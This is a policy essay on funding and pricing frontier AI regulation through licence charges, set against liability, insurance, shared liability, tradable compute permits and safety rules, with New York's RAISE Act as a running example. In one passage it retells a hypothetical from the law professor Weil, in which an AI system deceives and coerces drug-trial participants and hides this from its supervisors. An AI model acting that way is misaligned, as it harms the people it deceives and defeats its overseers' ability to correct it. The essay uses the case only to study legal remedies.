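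The shares must be "pro rata", but the Act does not specify proportional to what. The department has several precedents. It divides the cost of supervising insurers according to their premiums. For banks and cryptocurrency firms, the law requires only "just and reasonable" proportions. The department's rule for cryptocurrency firms bases each firm's share on the assets it holds for customers and the transactions it handles, according to CryptoSlate's *New York NYDFS Virtual Currency Assessment Regulation*.

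The choice could matter a good deal to the smallest payer. In this invented example, five developers share costs of $10 million:

| Annual revenue | Equal shares | Shares in proportion to revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $70 billion | $2 million | $7 million |
| $20 billion | $2 million | $2 million |
| $8 billion | $2 million | $800,000 |
| $1.4 billion | $2 million | $140,000 |
| $600 million | $2 million | $60,000 |

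The department could also try dividing the bill by training compute or test scores, if the courts accepted that as "pro rata". The total would still equal the regulator's costs, but New York would learn how well a capability measure stands up to developers' objections while only a few million dollars were at stake.

The costs will probably be modest at first. In September 2026 Hochul announced a deputy director as the first full-time hire for the new office, DIGIT. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The attorney general has since announced a separate unit to enforce the law and was still hiring for it in November.

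The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, for example when a large developer fails to report a serious incident or breaks its own safety framework. DIGIT can impose $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file its disclosure statement. A full year of this penalty is $365,000, which a company with Anthropic's recent revenue earns in less than three minutes. For an unpaid bill, DIGIT can levy "an amount equal to the assessments owed". Refusing to pay doubles the cost if this amount is added to the original debt, but a developer loses nothing by waiting if it only replaces the debt.

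Those penalties may well be enough for a bill of $2 million, because large companies rarely want to be known for breaking the law over so little, but they would not be enough for a charge of $100 million. New York has a stronger sanction against banks and insurers. If one is 30 days late with a payment, the department can suspend its licence, and the licence ends automatically 90 days after the notice unless the company pays or the department extends the suspension. That power covers licences under the banking, insurance and financial services laws, but the RAISE Act is part of the state's general business law and contains no similar provision.

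Suspending an AI licence also achieves little if the developer cannot switch the model off. Spangler reported that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a federal bill in July 2026 that would require developers to remain able to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems.

Other states are adding their own laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). PYMNTS's *New York Bill Would Raise AI Safety Regulations* (2026) reports that two New York legislators introduced a bill in October that would add incident disclosures and independent safety oversight and toughen enforcement.

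### Federal review without a fee

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" for reviewing frontier models and expressly avoided creating a mandatory licence. The legal forum Just Security argued that the order could not have created one without authority from Congress, and that the courts would quickly stop any attempt.

In practice the review soon looked compulsory. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June, and Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July, according to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called this a de facto involuntary licensing regime. An article from the Center for American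 Progress, a think tank on the other side of American politics, reached much the same conclusion.

Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final but did not publish it. None of these accounts mentions a charge for the review. A charge would be harder to impose informally than a delay. Officials can press a company to postpone a release and point to some existing power if it resists, but they can't charge it without legal authority.

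*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals before Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so it is the clearest licensing scheme of the three.
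- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to check models. Requirements in the original version, from July, varied with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and test models before internal use as well as before release. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

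Hashim and colleagues mention no fee in any of the bills, though their short comparison could easily have left out a clause on funding. Each bill would provide some of what a licence charge needs. Under MONITOR, the government could withhold approval until the developer paid. SAFE would give officials a view of internal models that no outside tester has now. But most of its measures would start only after 18 months, and by then developers will probably have replaced their current models more than once.

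### A European fee in court

The European Union already charges large technology companies for their own supervision. Under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, the European Commission supervises services with more than 45 million monthly users in the Union and bills them every year for the cost. Roughly, each service starts with

share = total cost × its users ÷ users of all the supervised services.

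A cap then limits what a provider pays to 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the previous year.

Suppose supervision costs €30 million and three platforms have 100 million users each. Each would owe €10 million. If one of them made a loss, its cap would be zero and the other two would have to pay €15 million each, which the cap would allow only if each had made a profit of at least €30 billion. Meta complained that a loss-making platform with a huge number of users pays nothing and leaves a larger share to its profitable competitors. The same cap would work badly for AI, because several frontier developers lose money while they build their most capable systems, which are supposed to attract the highest charges.

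Meta and TikTok challenged their first fees in the EU's General Court, which annulled the decisions that set them on 10 September 2025. The court found that the method for counting users was an essential part of the fee, and that the Commission should have set it in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament and member governments can block. The Commission had instead set it in the decisions addressed to individual companies. The court did not object to the duty to pay, and it left the fees in effect for up to twelve months so that the Commission could correct the error.

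The platforms therefore won on what looks like a technicality, but the same issue could matter more for AI, because capability is harder to measure than user numbers. In the invented charge based on ARC-AGI-3 scores, the choice of test setup alone changed OpenAI's bill by $80 million. A court that considers a method of counting users essential would be unlikely to let officials make that choice company by company. Yet the authority has to replace its tests every year or so as models become too capable for them, and a formal rule can take most of a year to make. The law could shorten this by fixing the procedure in advance, for example by specifying who chooses the tests and how they must link new scores to old ones.

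### Where a fee becomes a tax

A tax, unlike a cost-recovery fee, raises money for the government's wider purposes. Courts look at what a charge does rather than what it is called, and a charge well above the regulator's costs starts to look like a tax. If New York's supervision cost $10 million and the department collected $100 million, developers could reasonably object that the legislature had authorised only the first $10 million.

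A larger charge is still possible, but in the United States Congress would have to approve it. In 1974 the US Supreme Court held, in *National Cable Television Association v. United States*, that a federal agency could not recover its full costs from cable companies. The agency could charge them for what they received, but much of its work benefited the public. The court read the law narrowly because only Congress can levy taxes. In later cases it has given Congress considerable freedom to let agencies set charges. It upheld fees on pipeline operators in 1989 and telephone companies' contributions to a fund for affordable telephone and internet service in 2025. Congress could probably let a federal agency collect an AI charge based on expected losses, if the law specified what the money was for and how to set the amount.

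A California case comes closer to what Karnow had in mind. In 1991 the state began to charge companies whose products had contributed to lead contamination, and used the money to find and help children at risk of lead poisoning. A paint company called the charge an unlawful tax. California's Supreme Court disagreed in *Sinclair Paint* (1997), reasoning that a state may make companies pay to reduce the harm their products have done. But in 2010 voters passed Proposition 26, and most new state charges of this kind now count as taxes, which need a two-thirds majority in both houses of the legislature.

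Even under the older rule, an AI charge would have been harder to defend than a lead charge, because doctors can count the children with lead in their blood, while most of the AI disasters the charge is meant to cover haven't happened. The authority would have to show that the amount bears a reasonable relation to the harm, and estimates of the yearly chance of a disaster can differ a hundredfold.

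European law makes a similar distinction. Member governments can pass most rules for the single market by a qualified majority, but tax measures generally need all 27 to agree. A charge that only pays for supervision can avoid that requirement, but one that collects billions for a disaster fund might not.

An authority that wants to act soon should therefore start with a cost-recovery fee and ask the legislature for the power to charge more. The fee can pay for good tests and for staff who understand the models, both of which the authority would need to defend a larger charge.

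### Moving abroad and splitting the work

A developer could avoid a charge on training by training abroad. The usual solution is to charge for access to the market instead. The RAISE Act applies to models developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York, so a company that trains in another country and sells to New Yorkers still owes its share. This works as long as the market is worth more than the charge, as it clearly is when the charge is $2 million. It does not work for a model that a foreign company uses only in its own country, even though an accident with that model could reach New York over the internet.

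Several governments may also charge for the same risk. If a model is expected to cause $100 million in losses a year across the United States, and three states each bill the developer for the full amount, the developer pays $300 million. Each state could bill only for expected losses to its own residents, but a single national charge would be simpler. The White House objects to state AI laws on similar grounds. An official told Spangler that a "patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation". This objection supports a federal charge more than it supports having no charge at all.

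A rule against splitting one large training run into smaller ones is fairly easy to write. The RAISE Act counts the operations in the original run together with any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. It also counts affiliates' revenue, so a company can't get below the $500 million threshold by moving its model to a subsidiary.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, is harder to deal with. The small model can inherit much of the large one's ability, even though its own training run may use far fewer than 10^26 operations. The authority could require developers to add part of the large model's training computation to the small model's total, or to submit the small model to the same tests. Testing is better, because a company can distil a competitor's model by buying answers from it and may never know how that model was trained.

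### Models that anyone can download

Better record-keeping can't solve the problem of openly released weights. Once a developer has published a model, people can run it for years without paying anyone, and withdrawing the developer's licence does not remove their copies. The federal review does not help, because it reportedly exempts open-weight models made by US companies (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*).

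The authority could collect the whole charge at release. If a published model has an expected loss of $20 million a year and people are likely to use it for five years, the charge would be $100 million, ignoring interest. Alternatively, the developer could deposit $100 million and get back $20 million for each year without a serious loss. The developer would then have a reason to keep warning users and publishing fixes. Either way, the amount has to allow for better software that later makes the model more dangerous.

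Many developers of open models couldn't pay $100 million, so the charge would stop them from publishing. If a model's expected loss is $100 million and its benefits are smaller, it should stay private. But open models also help researchers, defenders and small companies, and the developers receive little of that benefit. A developer might therefore withhold a model that would bring the public $300 million in benefits. The authority could reduce the charge to reflect such benefits, though it would then have to estimate them as well as the harm.

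A more modest response is to charge the companies that make money from open models. Cloud companies that sell access to these models have revenue and usage records, and governments can collect from them even if the original developer is abroad. This leaves out people who run a model on their own machines. Most of them are harmless, but an attacker would have good reason to run a model this way.

### Higher prices and smaller competitors

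Developers will try to pass the charge on to customers. With a charge per use in a competitive market, economists estimate the share that customers bear as

share passed on = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity).

Elasticity measures how strongly the quantity supplied or demanded responds to price. If supply has an elasticity of 3 and demand an elasticity of 1, customers bear three quarters of the charge, so a charge of 10 cents an hour raises the price by 7.5 cents.

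A charge that developers pass on to customers can still be useful, because higher prices for riskier models give customers a reason to choose safer ones. A fixed yearly charge, however, does not raise the cost of serving one more customer, so the developer has less reason to raise its prices at once. The developer may still raise them later if the charge drives competitors out of the market.

That last possibility worries critics of licensing. AEI, a think tank that favours free markets, warned that a government licensing regime could become "a competitive moat that protects incumbents". A fixed charge makes this more likely. In the invented New York example, an equal share of $2 million takes 0.33% of the smallest developer's revenue and 0.003% of the largest's. Smaller companies also have fewer lawyers and testers to handle the paperwork.

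The RAISE Act deals with this by exempting developers with revenue of $500 million or less from the bill. That seems a sensible way to share out a regulator's costs, but if a charge is meant to rise with danger, the exemption would let some dangerous models escape it. A start-up that has raised $5 billion from investors, sold nothing, and trained a model with 10^27 operations would owe nothing, although its model might be as dangerous as any on the market. A better way to help small firms is to pay for their examinations with public money and let them defer the risk charge until they have income, while keeping the charge in proportion to the expected loss. The fund would lose money if a firm failed before paying, so the authority would have to limit how much each firm can defer.

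### A regulator that needs its licensees

A regulator may go easy on the companies that fund it. The US Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised, and some of them could switch to another regulator. Senate investigators later found that Washington Mutual alone had supplied about 12% to 15% of the agency's fees. Examiners had identified serious problems with the bank's mortgages for years, but the agency took little firm action until shortly before the bank collapsed in 2008. Congress abolished the agency in 2010. This doesn't prove that the agency held back because of the fees, and other regulators also missed dangers in those years.

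An AI regulator would have even fewer payers. If it kept the revenue from a charge that rose with capability, its budget would grow when it approved a more powerful model and shrink when it refused one. New York's cost-sharing rule avoids most of this problem because the office's total costs determine how much it collects. If one of five developers leaves, the other four pay more and the office loses no revenue. The office becomes vulnerable only when so few developers remain that they can credibly threaten to leave together.

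For a larger charge, the legislature could pay for the regulator with a small cost-recovery fee and put the risk charge into a separately managed fund, so that examiners would gain nothing from approving a dangerous model. The fund's managers would still want the income, so they should have no say in licensing decisions.

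## Licence charges compared with liability, insurance and permits

A legislature that doubts it could run such a fund has other ways to make developers bear the risks they create. It could rely on lawsuits, require private insurance, sell a limited number of permits, or prescribe precautions. The table compares these with a licence charge.

| Instrument | Who estimates the risk | When the developer pays | Whether it rewards care | What happens if the estimate is too low |
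|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence charge | The regulator, with help from experts | Before training or release, then yearly | Only through discounts for safeguards that somebody can check | Developers take too much risk and the fund runs short |
| Punitive damages | A jury, after a smaller accident | Years later, if a victim sues and wins | Yes, if developers expect juries to notice | Developers take too much risk |
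| Shared liability | Nobody, except to set each developer's share | After a catastrophe | Partly, through lower shares and pressure from competitors | The shares are unfair, but the total still matches the damage |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | Every year | Only if the insurer inspects | The insurer loses money, and may fail |
| Auctioned permits | The regulator, which sets the cap and the risk weights | Before training | Through lower risk weights | The regulator sells too many permits |
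| Safety rules | The regulator | When it takes the precautions | Only up to the required standard | The rules are too lax |

### Suing over near misses

A court that awards damages doesn't have to estimate how likely the accident was, because it has already happened. Liability loses this advantage for the largest disasters, because no developer could pay for them and there might be no court left to hear the case. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposed making developers pay for the risk of such disasters through the damages awarded for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

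Weil, an American law professor, imagines an AI system that has trouble recruiting patients for a trial of a risky drug. It deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe with average damage of $1 trillion:

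0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion.

The developer would owe this amount as punitive damages, on top of the compensation, and each participant would receive $20 million of it.

The $2 billion award makes the developer weigh the full risk only if a release like this always ends in a lawsuit. If nine out of ten equally risky releases never led to a lawsuit, a developer would expect to pay $200 million for each $2 billion of risk. Juries would have to award $20 billion to make up the difference, which many developers couldn't pay. Weil accepts that the method works badly if such warning shots are rare, but sees no strong reason to expect them to be.

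Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. Weil acknowledges this in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a LessWrong post, and would therefore award the highest damages where preventing the small harm would also have made a catastrophe less likely.

Trout raised four objections. Such awards would depart greatly from existing law and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Accidents that signal a catastrophic risk may be hard to find. Juries' estimates would vary widely and leave out much of what experts know. The signal to developers would be so indirect that they might prefer to spend their money on lawyers.

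Weil's writings answer some of this. American courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and dislike awards far above the compensation (in the drug trial they are 200 times as high), but a legislature could change these rules before any accident happens. As for accuracy, every policy on AI risk relies on some estimate, and a jury at least knows how the system failed. Weil added in an AXRP interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), that juries can be quite inaccurate as long as they don't systematically err in one direction, because developers respond to the award they expect on average.

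That last argument holds only for developers that can pay the highest awards. Suppose juries award nothing half the time and $4 billion the other half. The average award is the correct $2 billion, but a developer with $3 billion in assets can pay at most $3 billion, so it expects to pay $1.5 billion on average.

A better argument is that juries know more, but a regulator could use the same information. After a near miss, the regulator could raise next year's charge for every developer with a similar system, without waiting for a trial.

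Weil also argues that a tax suits carbon dioxide better than AI. Every tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, whoever emits it, while two AI systems of the same size can carry very different risks. This is a strong objection to a charge based only on computing power, but a weaker one to a charge with discounts for tested safeguards.

Liability also has gaps. In one of Weil's examples, Meta publishes a model that helps Chinese developers catch up, OpenAI hurries in response, and OpenAI's next system causes an accident. No court would hold Meta liable. A surcharge for advancing the frontier might not apply to Meta either, if its model only helped others catch up.

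### Making competitors share the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a frontier developer causes a catastrophe it can't pay for, all other frontier developers should pay the rest. Each would pay according to its riskiness, which a formula could approximate from computing power, parameter count and revenue. Nuclear operators' retrospective premiums are similar but don't vary with how risky each reactor is.

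If a catastrophe costs $50 billion and the responsible developer can pay only $20 billion, $30 billion remains. Four competitors with risk scores of 40, 30, 20 and 10 would owe $12 billion, $9 billion, $6 billion and $3 billion of it. This has an advantage over a licence charge because nobody has to know beforehand how likely the catastrophe is.

If there is a 1% chance of such a catastrophe each year, the riskiest of the four developers could save an average of $20 million a year by lowering its score from 40 to 30, which would reduce its share to $10 billion. It would save $60 million a year by persuading its competitors to take precautions that halve the chance. This supports Friedman's main hope, that developers would monitor one another.

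It is less clear that competitors could check on each other. Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's published assessment because it could help competitors, so it is unlikely to show it to them. Friedman suggests outside audits and safety agreements between developers, with an exemption from antitrust law if necessary. An auditor could tell competitors a developer's grade without revealing the evidence behind it.

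A developer might take more risks if others will pay for its failures. Friedman's simplest answer is to make it exhaust its own assets first. But letting a developer go bankrupt could stop useful safety work or put its technology in worse hands, so the law might require the others to pay before then and treat their payments as loans.

The scheme also depends on courts holding the first developer liable, since otherwise there is nothing to share. Its payments, like retrospective premiums, come due just when a disaster may have ruined the whole industry. A charge collected beforehand avoids this problem but requires estimating the risk.

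### What cyber insurance suggests

Compulsory insurance leaves the estimate of risk to a company that loses money if the estimate is wrong. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, prefers this to inspection by auditors whom developers choose and pay, because leniency brings an auditor more business but makes an insurer pay more claims. However, an insurer can't lose more than its own capital, and Weil concedes that extreme catastrophes would hardly affect premiums because they would bankrupt the insurer too.

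Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, doubt that insurers would do much even about smaller risks. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to help the cyber insurance market grow. The hope was that insurers would learn from their claims which precautions worked and offer discounts to customers that took them.

Cyber insurers mostly gave little or no discount for better security. They relied on long questionnaires, which miss important details. For example, a company can truthfully say that it requires a second proof of identity at login and still have forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Most insurers couldn't tell careful customers from careless ones, so they set prices by revenue and industry. After ransomware surged in 2019 and 2020, many customers' premiums doubled or tripled.

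Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, add that competition made insurers reluctant to inspect, because customers and brokers preferred light checks. The lawyers insurers provided after an attack sometimes didn't want a record of which safeguards had been in place, because victims could use it in court. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require reports and audits instead, but acknowledge that regulators face many of the same difficulties in choosing safeguards.

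Trout expanded on that concession in December 2025, replying that a government agency would struggle with the same estimates because nearly all the expertise is in the AI industry. This is as much an objection to a licence charge as a defence of insurance. A licensing authority can compel disclosure and has no customers to lose, so it would avoid two of the problems that cyber insurers had. It would still lack loss data, and its knowledge would go out of date as quickly as an insurer's.

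Trout also argued that even crude prices are useful. Suppose an insurer charges $1 million for every thousand agents a company runs, whatever its safeguards. Buying a safeguard won't lower the company's premium, but the company won't run another thousand agents unless they earn more than $1 million. The premium therefore limits how many agents the company runs, but gives it no reason to run them more carefully. A charge on computing power would have the same effect.

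Insurers can also refuse to cover anyone who doesn't take certain precautions. Trout (2026) reports in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some basic requirements.

The two sides agree that cyber insurers can stay solvent with crude prices. In 2017, when the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused about $3 billion in insured losses, cyber insurers' claims came to only 32.4% of their premiums. Trout treats anything below 40% as a sign of overcharging, so this figure doesn't show that the prices were accurate. The two sides disagree about whether AI insurers would do more than cyber insurers have done to make their customers careful.

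The best evidence for Trout's side comes from pollution insurance. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies more careless, but insurance against catastrophes such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have made them safer. Trout would therefore require only a few frontier developers to insure against named catastrophes, for perhaps $2 billion or more each. Trout would also bar them from insuring through their own subsidiaries, as the largest technology companies would otherwise do. Requiring many companies to carry $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm would give insurers much less reason to inspect any of them. The evidence from storage tanks is only partly encouraging, because inspectors can probably recognise a leaking tank more easily than a dangerous AI system.

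Ordinary insurers would probably refuse such large cover. Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, which could borrow the developers' engineers. If they didn't form one, the government could force insurers to create a joint pool at a higher price.

Investors could provide some of the money. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, suggest that a licence could require developers to issue catastrophe bonds. They assume an expected loss of 2% a year and expect investors to demand 10% to 14%, so developers would pay five to seven times the expected loss. If five developers paid $10 million each, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million, at most 0.5% of the cost of a $100 billion disaster. (Reti runs a company that measures AI risk.)

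Trout is most critical of public compensation funds that collect a flat tax, such as the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which charges a fixed amount per barrel. A careful oil company pays the same rate as a careless one, and the fund pays for the damage either way. Trout considers such a fund reasonable only alongside strict regulation. An AI fund that charged every developer the same rate per unit of computing power would have the same fault, so it should make developers pay the first part of any loss themselves.

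### Selling a limited number of permits

A charge sets the price of training and leaves developers to decide how much to do, whereas a permit system limits the total and leaves the price to the market. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, February 2026) proposes limiting the computing power available for high-stakes training runs and auctioning tradable permits to use it. Each developer would have a multiplier based on independent evaluations, so a developer with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run.

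Suppose a permit covers 10^24 operations and sells for $500,000. A run of 4 × 10^26 operations would normally need 400 permits. A developer with a multiplier of 0.5 would need 200, costing $100 million, while one with a multiplier of 1.5 would need 600, costing $300 million. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to invest in safeguards that evaluators can recognise.

The multiplier also makes the cap less firm than it looks. If every developer earned a multiplier of 0.5, the same number of permits would allow twice as much training. Total risk would stay the same if the safeguards halved the risk of that training, but it would rise if the evaluators had overestimated the safeguards. The regulator therefore still has to estimate risk, even though the auction sets the price.

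Christoph acknowledges that computing power has the usual weaknesses as a measure and that carbon markets started badly. The European Union issued too many permits, and their price crashed. But regulators later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47%.

An AI permit market would have far fewer buyers. With five frontier developers, the richest could buy more permits than it needed just to keep them from the others. The regulator could limit how many permits each developer may hold, or make unused permits expire.

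Auctions can raise money for a fund, but many emissions schemes give most permits away. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026), which argues for cutting the computing power used to run AI systems for the sake of efficiency, describes one common rule that bases each company's allowance on its past emissions. For AI, such a rule would favour today's largest developers and raise nothing for victims. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Larsen and colleagues, 2026) proposes auctioning permits to build computing hardware and robots, and paying the revenue to all citizens as a dividend. Developers would have to pay before they built anything, which would make the charge hard to evade, but the dividend would leave no money set aside for accidents.

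### When a cap is safer than a charge

In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when a regulator should fix a price and when it should fix a quantity. An AI regulator doesn't know how much developers gain from more computing power, so after it sets a charge, they may train far more than it expected. A cap prevents that, but may also stop training that would have been worth the risk.

Let c be the amount by which the gain from one more unit of computing power falls with each unit developers use. Let b be the amount by which the harm from one more unit rises, and σ the typical size of the regulator's mistake about the gain. In the simplest version of Weitzman's result, the average advantage of a charge over a cap is

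σ²(c − b) ÷ 2c².

A charge is better than a cap if c is larger than b, and worse if c is smaller. The table shows what happens if the regulator underestimates the gain from every unit by $10 million.

| c | b | Extra units that would be worth the risk | Extra units under a charge | Cost of the mistake under a charge | Cost of the mistake under a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $4 million | 2 | 10 | $160 million | $10 million |
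| $4 million | $1 million | 2 | 2.5 | $0.6 million | $10 million |

In the first row, harm rises steeply and developers respond strongly to a small error in the price. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) summarises this part of Weitzman's result, that a wrong price leads to a large error in quantity when firms' marginal costs are fairly flat.

Losses from ordinary accidents probably rise roughly in step with use, so b is close to zero and a charge works well. A cap is safer if models above some capability level could help someone build a biological weapon, because the harm then rises steeply just past that level. Developers' responses are also especially hard to predict near the frontier, where being first may be very valuable.

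In this simple model, a cap does no better than a charge when the regulator misjudges the harm. If the regulator underestimates the harm from each unit by $10 million, it sets the charge too low or the cap too high, and the average cost is the same either way. The regulator also has to lower a cap on computing power as algorithms improve.

### Permission for a price

A developer that pays $100 million to cover a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster may conclude that it has bought the right to take that risk, even though the people who might die never agreed to it.

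There is some evidence that prices can change people's sense of what they may do. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied Israeli day-care centres that introduced a small fine for parents who picked up their children late. Late pick-ups roughly doubled and did not fall when the fine ended. Parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of a service. Companies may be less prone to guilt than parents, and a larger fine might have worked, but the result is a good reason not to present the licence charge as payment for permission.

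A licence answers the objection if the regulator can refuse to grant it. Car owners pay tax on their cars, but paying it doesn't entitle them to drive drunk. Similarly, a developer would have to meet safety conditions as well as pay the charge, and couldn't pay extra to avoid them.

Guerreiro and colleagues give an economic reason for keeping the power to refuse. Suppose a system might cause $10 billion of harm, and the regulator puts the chance at 1% while the developer puts it at 0.1%. If the developer pays only after harm occurs, its expected bill is $100 million by the regulator's estimate but $10 million by its own. The regulator could correct for this by making the bill ten times as large, but it doesn't know the developer's estimate.

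Charging $100 million in advance would remove that discount, but the developer would still decide how much to test the system based on what it expected the tests to find. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose that the regulator either allow the release or require a trial with a limited number of users, then use the results to allow wider release or withdraw the system. In their model, this gives the best outcome without anyone having to know the developer's beliefs. However, it works only if the regulator can reverse a release, which it can't do once somebody has stolen or published the model.

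Setting a safety rule requires a less precise estimate of risk than setting a charge does. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million a year and would halve the annual chance of a $10 billion loss. The precaution is worth requiring if that chance is above 1 in 5,000, so experts whose estimates range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 can agree on the rule. A charge equal to the expected loss would be between $10 million and $100 million a year, depending on the estimate.

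To write safety rules, a regulator has to know which precautions work. Weil objects to relying on rules mainly because nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe, so no list of requirements would be enough. Developers that meet the rules also have little reason to look for better methods, while a charge can reward them for finding some.

### Dividing the work

The instruments can cover different parts of the same risk. In an invented example, a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss and a 0.1% chance of causing a $50 billion loss. Its expected loss is $10 million + $50 million = $60 million a year.

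| Part of each loss | Who pays | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| First $2 billion | Private insurer | $12 million |
| Next $18 billion | Frontier developers together | $18 million |
| Anything above $20 billion | Public fund | $30 million |

The licence charge should then start from $30 million, because insurance and shared liability already cover the rest. If the regulator charged for the full $60 million, developers would pay twice for the first $20 billion of each loss.

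Insurers would also provide a useful check on the regulator. If they raised their premiums by half after a new model came out and the regulator left its charge unchanged, either the insurers or the regulator would probably be wrong about the risk.

Weil would make insurance a condition of the licence. The regulator would set the required cover according to the worst harm a system could do, and the developer could release the system only if an insurer agreed to provide that cover at a price the developer could afford. Officials would not have to weigh benefits against risks, but the approach works only up to the largest policy anyone will sell, which Weil put at around $10 billion in 2024. If a system needs more cover than that, the requirement becomes a ban unless a public fund provides the rest.

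For dangers that rise suddenly, the regulator should set a limit that developers can't pay to exceed, and apply the charge below that limit. Basic precautions, such as protecting a model from theft, can be a condition of every licence.

Punitive damages would still be useful when a developer had hidden a risk from the regulator and so paid too little. The court could estimate the correct charge and subtract what the developer had paid. Weil told AXRP that judges sometimes treat a regulatory scheme as a replacement for liability, so legislators would have to state explicitly in the law that paying the charge does not protect a developer from lawsuits.
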